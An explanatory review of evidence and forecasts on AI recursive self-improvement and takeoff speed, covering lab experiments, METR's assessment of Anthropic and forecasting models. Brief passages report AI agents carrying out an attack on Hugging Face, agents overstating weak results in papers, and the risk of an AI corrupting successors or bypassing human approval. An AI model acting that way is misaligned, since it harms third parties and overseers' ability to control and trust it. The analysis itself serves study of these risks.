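All these estimates come from a period when research staff and computing power grew together. Staff at the leading companies grew by two to three times a year, and the total supply of AI chips grew by about 3.3 times. When two inputs rise at similar rates, it is very hard to tell how much progress each caused.

The difference can decide whether an explosion occurs. By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. Suppose that labour accounts for a third of research effort, chips account for the rest, and *σ* is 1. Tripling the number of AI researchers without adding chips would then raise research effort by only 44%. A return of 1.4, as in image recognition, would fall to about 0.5, and the original return would have to exceed 3 for software progress to accelerate.

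If software improvements reduced the compute needed for each experiment as quickly as they multiplied AI researchers, the numbers of researchers and experiments would in effect grow together, and the original return would apply. The disagreement about the value of small experiments therefore matters at least as much as the precise return measured in the past.

Human researchers may also be a poor guide to AI researchers. Most of the estimates assume that ideas get harder to find at the same rate for AIs as for humans, but AIs may divide up research better or worse than humans do.

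In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) concluded that the evidence for an explosion was suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data were weak and the models left out important features. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure the bottleneck directly, in which a company would randomly give some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents instead of extra researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

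## Experiments with AI agents and figures from the laboratories

Until recently, AI systems could do too little research for anyone to test these models of self-improvement directly. Since 2025, companies and university researchers have tested how well AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor) do AI research. The leading companies also publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own work. In most cases they are assessing their own products, and outsiders can check very little of what they report.

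### Tasks with a fixed score

Agents do best when a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and the model has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

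The size of such a speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. Removing all the waste makes code 50 times faster if it wasted 98% of its running time, but only twice as fast if it wasted half. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure does not measure a speed-up of real training, and considers it more informative to compare the models with each other and with a person. That comparison suggests very rapid progress on one part of research, though Anthropic designed, ran and reported the test itself.

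METR ran a test that started from much better code. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Contestants have made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder reports that METR had six AI models work separately on a heavily optimised version from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. The models made only small gains. METR estimated that people had needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% of speed-up, with most of that time spent on ideas that didn't work. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speed-up of about 4%. METR stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

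Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises code to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. Suppose some code allows 100 equally valuable improvements, and a person would need one hour to find each of the 60 easiest and ten hours for each of the other 40. An agent that found the easy ones instantly would make 60% of the improvements but save only 60 of the 460 hours, or 13%. It would look impressive on code that nobody had optimised but add little at a company that had already made the easy improvements.

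Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an AI safety problem: how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. That is about ten times as long as two people would work in a forty-hour week, but each hour cost less than $25.

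The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The more serious limitation is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. A method that works only on small models doesn't help an AI build a better successor, and testing whether it works on large models takes large experiments.

### Research without a fixed score

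Much research can't be scored automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, further credit for GPUs and full web access, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any other submission.

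The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. However, they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never received an acceptance, and responded mostly by adding caveats.

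Both agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their credit for AI models unspent, so lack of time or money doesn't explain the failure. An agent that thought ten times as fast would presumably have abandoned the same ideas after one hour instead of ten. If poor judgement is the obstacle, running more or faster copies may not help much, and the loop has to wait until somebody trains a model with better judgement.

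Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to test more papers with newer models.

AI-written papers have done better in blind peer review, and the main conference of a leading language-research association accepted one. Kirgis and colleagues give good reasons to discount such successes. A developer can submit many papers and mention only those that reviewers accept, and acceptance is partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

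Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

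Anthropic also argues that judgement may matter less than it seems to, because great ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this kind of work. The argument makes a gradual speed-up more plausible, but it gives less support to a rapid intelligence explosion, because making something larger usually means a bigger training run, which is among the slowest parts of the loop.

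### Adding more agents

Trammell named NanoGPT training as a suitable task for his proposed test of increasingly large groups of agents. METR's NanoGPT test doesn't show when extra agents stop being useful, because each of its six models worked alone. Kirgis and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched NanoGPT training settings on a large scale and beat a human baseline. That result compares agents with people, so it doesn't show whether twice as many agents would have made twice as much progress.

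Ramez Naam earlier argued against a rapid intelligence explosion by pointing to the complexity of the problems involved, and has since looked at experiments with groups of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) concludes that extra agents often help a group solve a problem sooner but do much less to help it solve harder problems. The gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, and they are far smaller than those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like.

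Simple probability partly explains this pattern. If each of 100 agents independently has a 5% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%, but that falls to about one in ten thousand if each agent's chance is one in a million. Copies of the same model also tend to fail in the same way, so real groups do worse than these figures. Somebody also has to recognise the right answer. That is easy if the answer is a faster program, but the agents in the NeurIPS experiment couldn't tell when they had solved their problem adequately.

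In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous mathematical problem within days, a striking example in favour of the opposite view. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* suggests that developers may have found a new way to turn computing power into ability, at least up to a point. It also reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. Experiments on models without such training may therefore understate what groups can do.

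Mathematics is an especially favourable case, though, because agents can try many lines of proof at once and check each step by reasoning alone, without waiting for a training run. A single success also doesn't show how many of the 10,000 agents were needed. Trammell's experiment would be more informative because it would vary the number of agents on a task that is part of building AI.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

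In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled person a few days. The announcement came with data on how often OpenAI's models had completed real research tasks with and without human help.

The models did much worse without help. Naam reports in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that they completed 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, an AI that had to do ten such tasks in a row would succeed only 22% of the time if one failure ruined the sequence. Agents can often notice and fix their mistakes, so the real figure may be higher, but a research project contains far more than ten tasks, and many are longer.

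Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, based on benchmark results, to succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person about four hours. In OpenAI's own research, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, a sixteenth as long. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer, while research at a company often has neither, so a large gap is not surprising.

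Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and "led" doesn't mean Claude worked alone. Naam points out that on the same chart Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. These figures measure how the work is divided between people and AI, not how much sooner it gets done.

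The companies also publicise individual successes, which are even harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card, OpenAI's description of the model and its safety tests.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR has produced the most direct evidence on the pace of the whole process. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate,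 and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result, that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

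METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers told METR that they used Claude mostly as an assistant, although there were signs that work done entirely by AI would soon play a larger part.

The index could exaggerate the gain because it covers easily checked tasks, where agents do best. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look better. But METR thought its estimate might prove too low if AI took over more of the research.

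Outsiders can verify little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He may well be right, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement of data that METR itself found hard to interpret.

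Anthropic's estimates had been rising towards METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated from figures in it that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of the pace of research that it could attribute to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up by a factor of 1.5 or more in this card and 1.7 in a later card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher still because it included newer, unreleased models.

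The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters for safety policy but very little for foom. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. But even at twice the old pace, a year's progress takes six months. AI research would have to go 120 times as fast as before to make ten years' progress in a month.

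### Why a large gain on one step changes so little

The companies also report increases much larger than twofold, but most of these measure activity, or how productive people feel.

| What increased | By how much | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used per OpenAI researcher | 124 times | OpenAI |
| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model, October 2026 | 12 times | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
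| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times | Anthropic staff, in a poll |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Experiments run per OpenAI researcher | 1.6 times | OpenAI |

The figures from staff polls are the weakest. People answered the polls quickly, and METR considered the 12-fold figure very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and wording of such a survey, and noted how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold, and that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

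Even if everyone reported their own productivity accurately, the company as a whole would speed up by less than its individual workers, because of Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code used to take 30% of the time needed to improve a model and now goes eight times as fast. The whole process becomes only 1.36 times as fast, and would be only 1.43 times as fast if writing code took no time at all. Anthropic already has this problem, since its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. Its staff also have far more ideas than they can follow up.

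Some of the extra work isn't part of the loop in which AI helps build better AI. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of software error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. Nobody was waiting for those fixes, so they didn't bring the next model four years closer.

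When everyone is waiting on a single step, speeding it up can help a great deal. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two to three days. Such delays may be common in AI research, but the companies haven't published enough to show how much of the total time is lost to them.

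The same gap between activity and results appears in ordinary software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but increased software releases by only 30%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and make the parts work together.

The supply of chips also limits AI research. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Naam compares the growth in tokens with the 1.6-fold increase in experiments and sees sharply diminishing returns. On those figures, each doubling of tokens went with only about 7% more experiments. Agents could be wasting most of their tokens, or the chips could already have been busy. Agents might also have made each experiment more useful, which a count of experiments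 wouldn't measure.

A large gain in researchers' productivity could produce roughly the acceleration that METR measured. If labour again counts as a third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution is 1, making every researcher 12 times as productive raises research effort only 2.3 times, and a fourfold gain raises it 1.6 times. These weights are guesses, and the poll results are unreliable, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But the calculation shows that a company's staff can feel many times more productive while its models improve only twice as fast.

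Progress could speed up quite suddenly after years of modest gains, because under Amdahl's law most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few steps. This wouldn't happen if one of those steps, such as a long training run, couldn't be shortened.

### How strong the feedback is

A twofold speed-up could be a one-time benefit of better tools, or the start of an acceleration that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the capabilities index raised research productivity by about 9%, and that a self-sustaining acceleration would need about 15%, or feedback roughly 1.7 times as strong. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them describe that calibration as very loose and a first draft, and say the most uncertain part is the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress. They write that a shortage of data, computing power or experiments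 could end an acceleration early, but that the evidence for each of these limits is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He thinks even an AI that did all the research itself would face diminishing returns, because each further improvement needs more computing power and more research. He calls the estimate tentative and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The two estimates were made in the same year but differ by a factor of three or more, which suggests that nobody knows very well how strong the feedback is.

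Newer evidence has weakened one of Naam's arguments. According to the summary in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he saw no sign in September 2026 that AI progress had accelerated. METR's report now provides such a sign, at least for one company. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but the unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. This evidence doesn't refute Naam's point about diminishing returns, because progress can accelerate for a while even if the feedback is too weak to sustain the acceleration.

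The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached similar conclusions to Naam's by a different route. According to Noahpinion, they found that each unit of AI progress had cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He expects AI research to follow the pattern of mathematics, where AI systems went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026, mostly by very persistently pursuing easy opportunities that people had missed. That could produce a burst of progress. How long it lasted would depend on how many easy opportunities were left, and METR's experience with heavily optimised NanoGPT code suggests that they can run out.

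METR found no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress within the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. This doesn't show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips, the condition that matters most for a rapid intelligence explosion. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not find that the compute had stopped growing.

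The report also gives rare evidence of how long a generation of models takes. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. If each model counts as one round of improvement, a round took one to two months, and ten rounds would take most of a year or longer. It isn't clear how much each model helped build the next, or whether Anthropic trained each one from scratch. If Anthropic didn't, a full round takes longer than these dates suggest.

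## Forecasts of takeoff speed

Several forecasters revised their forecasts within days of METR's report on Anthropic, mostly by changing the date at which they expect AI to take over AI research. Whether a rapid intelligence explosion is realistic depends more on how long AI would then need to get far beyond human ability.

### Dates and durations

Most surveys cover only when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined AGI strictly, as an AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates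 don't show how fast respondents expect takeoff to be, since someone who answered 2050 might expect a takeoff of a week or of thirty years.

In its 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked about an intelligence explosion. It described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct, but only a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions 30 years after first matching them. These answers are hard to reconcile, and I suspect many respondents had not thought about either question for long.

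Forecasters also disagree about what counts as fast. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, and a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote of "weeks or less". Forecasters today often call a takeoff fast if it takes less than a year. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff in that sense is likely may still give almost no probability to foom.

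### Davidson's two models

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of takeoff based on computing power. He split AI research into many tasks and assumed that AI would take over more of them as effective compute grew. He measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years, with roughly a 25% chance of less than one year. He guessed that superintelligence would follow within another year unless people chose to go slower.

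In this model, companies kept buying more chips, and AI helped to design better ones. The result depended heavily on how much computing AGI would need. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement was only about 10³¹ FLOP, he put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at 40% and in under three years at 70%. One likely reason is that companies can quickly multiply the size of their training runs while the runs are still cheap.

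In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden later guessed that, on a fixed stock of chips, there was about a 60% chance that better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They gave about a 20% chance to more than ten years in less than one. Even ten years of progress in a year is much slower than foom, though these estimates don't rule out a small chance of something faster.

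Their simulation needs three main inputs: how much faster research goes when AI first takes it over, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated the last from interviews, and one of the two authors conceded in a LessWrong discussion that this estimate was especially speculative. He agreed that a critic could reasonably use a much wider range and so give more weight to really dramatic explosions. But a wider range could also include lower limits, which would give more weight to explosions that end early.

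The simulation represents every gain as more AI workers running in parallel. If larger workforces are harder to use well, as Trammell suspects, the same software gains would produce less progress.

### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. It divides progress toward superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, its research taste comes to match the best human researcher's, which makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, it advances to superintelligence, defined as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

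The supply of chips matters at every stage. Once AI writes all the code, further gains in coding hardly help, because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment, so taste largely determines whether the third stage accelerates. In the model, the company's stock of chips can also grow during takeoff.

To isolate the effect of taste, the AI Futures Project calculated how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take without new chips or better coding. With the median inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in *AI 2027* each took about 30% less time than the last. The table compares the two, assuming the first doubling takes a month.

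| Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% longer | 26 months | 5 months |
| The same | 10 months | 1 month |
| 30% shorter | 3.2 months | 1.2 days |

The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrank at least as steeply as in *AI 2027*.

The calculation in the last row leaves out training time. If each doubling needs one new training run and each run takes at least a week, the ten doublings take 3.9 months instead of 3.2. If each run takes at least a month, the ten doublings take ten months. Training time can therefore rule out a takeoff within weeks and still allow one within a few months.

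Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, used his own inputs to estimate how long AI would take to go from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The simulations gave a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. Lifland then used his judgement to raise these to 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure more, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip design, chip production and wider economic automation. These would have time to matter over three years, though he thought they might have a substantial effect within even one.

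In the simulations, an early start usually goes with a fast takeoff, because inputs that make AI useful to researchers sooner also make the later feedback stronger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wasn't sure this was right. He suggested that a late start might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, because by then a vast stock of chips would have built up and the first methods to reach human level would probably waste most of their computing power. A long wait for better software could therefore make a software explosion more abrupt.

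### Forecasts since October 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", the system at the end of the second stage, would exist before 2029.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's report, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with the most aggressive version of their model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November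 2026.

They checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May moved the date later, because it implied slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations.

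These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on the same data from Anthropic. METR wrote that even Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

Some of the new forecasts concern duration. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, reached a similar figure by naive extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Her figure depends on the acceleration compounding, which is the point in dispute.

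Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three lectures that month. He expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics, according to the summary in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Christiano was for years the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, so his view is some evidence that the recent data are persuasive, but he is largely responding to the same developments as everybody else.

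Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thought much of the update was overdue, since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another well-known forecaster of AI progress, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

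Company leaders have mostly talked about the need to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for a slower pace so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Amodei's remark is about whether recursive self-improvement has started, and it is compatible with the process taking years to produce large gains.

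The central forecasts here either describe a takeoff of about a year or give only a date. Someone who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is unrealistic on conventional chips could accept all of them.

### A sceptic's model of research

Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, offers a model in which tests set the pace. A researcher faces a pool of ideas, of which a share *r* are useful. With probability *β*, which stands for intelligence, the researcher picks the best idea, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that the next test is useful is therefore

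*β* + (1 − *β*)*r*.

If half of all ideas are useful, a researcher with a *β* of 0.9 has a 95% chance and one with a *β* of 0.1 has a 55% chance, so the cleverer one progresses only 1.7 times as fast. If one idea in a hundred is useful, the ratio rises to 8.3, but it can never exceed nine, the ratio of their intelligence scores.

A test takes equally long however intelligent the researcher is. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose ideas perfectly needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. He concludes that intelligence speeds up research by a large multiple only where most ideas are bad, and that research can remain slow even after such a speedup.

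The ceiling follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence, because nobody can choose better than perfectly from a given pool of ideas. A cleverer researcher might also think of ideas outside the pool, or invent a quicker test, such as training a small model to predict how a large one will behave.

Luuk's chain of conditions also begins with a superintelligent AI that already exists. He mainly asks how fast it could then gain power over the physical world, for example by inventing new technology. That is a different kind of takeoff from a rise in ability, and an AI's ability could rise within months even if gaining physical power took it years. Luuk accepts that purely digital work allows much quicker trial and error. AI research is digital, but some of its tests are training runs that last weeks, so his argument applies to the extent that those runs can't be shortened or replaced.

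### What the speed would change

Suppose first that the whole takeoff lasts two weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. With a similar delay, half of the takeoff would be over before the developer understood what was happening. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, so an outside review like that would finish too late to help. Only precautions already in place could help, such as the limits on monthly capability gains or compulsory pauses at set levels that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions as options.

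A takeoff of nine months would leave time for several outside reviews, and developers could test each new model before using it to build the next, but they would have much less time to understand the results. If those nine months contained ten years of progress at the old rate and a new model appeared every month or two, each would be one to two years of progress ahead of the last. Ord points out that large jumps between releases take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. He also warns that one AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and a developer in a hurry would be less likely to notice.

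Over five years, people would use many intermediate systems widely enough to discover their faults. Governments could pass laws and then correct them. Even a takeoff that is slow by these standards would be difficult, because five years is a short time to negotiate an international treaty or retrain a workforce.

Takeoff speed also affects how far one developer can pull ahead. If a rival is three months behind, the leader in a two-week takeoff finishes before the rival starts. If the leader's research instead becomes ten times faster and stays that way, the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress before the rival starts. In a steady five-year takeoff, the leader has covered only 5% of the distance by then. Copying narrows these gaps. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and possibly the trained model too, although a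 thief would have little time to use either in a two-week takeoff.

A takeoff that depends on new chips needs factories and power stations, which other countries can see and try to delay, but a takeoff through software could happen inside existing data centres with few outward signs.

People could also deliberately slow a takeoff by requiring approval for important steps. When Luuk added such delays to his digital simulation, the very intelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The delays hurt the better agent more because it wasted so little time on anything else. This is encouraging, provided the AI can't bypass the approval.

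### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of dates have a mixed record. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, but in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both settled on the late 2020s, which looks much better now than it did for most of the time since. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of 2050 for AI with an impact at least as large as the industrial revolution's. Davidson's 2023 model gave 2040 for AGI, but the AI Futures Project finds that it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster growth in computing and algorithms since then.

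In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave a forecast specific enough to check in detail. They described a takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which they considered the single most likely year, though their medians were later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted, and raised this to about 75% with more data. At 65%, the year-long takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings could be right, because they are about different things.

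The group's own dates have shifted a good deal in both directions. Its December 2025 model put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Corrections to the model caused more of that change than new evidence did. The earlier model had in effect ignored diminishing returns to software research. It had also left out the computing needed for experiments, and including that added about a year by itself. Eleven months later, METR's report brought the forecasts back to 2027 for an even more demanding milestone.

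Small changes in assumptions can have the same effect. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It notes that changing one of those 33 could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of METR's time horizon gets easier or harder than the last, and nobody can yet measure it well.

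Extrapolating a trend is risky because the trend may end. The clock speeds of leading desktop processors rose from about 200 megahertz in 1995 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. At that rate they would have passed 1,300 gigahertz by 2022, but they had reached only about 5.5, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, an acceleration that began in October 2025 only weakly supports a forecast for 2027.

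None of these results tests a forecast of how long a takeoff will last, because no takeoff has been completed. A forecaster who got the date right may have been right about chips and benchmarks and still be wrong about what happens once AI research proceeds without people. Davidson and Houlden's 20% mostly reflects their views on diminishing returns and how much software can still improve. Anyone who has already considered the evidence on those two questions should change their mind very little on learning the percentage.
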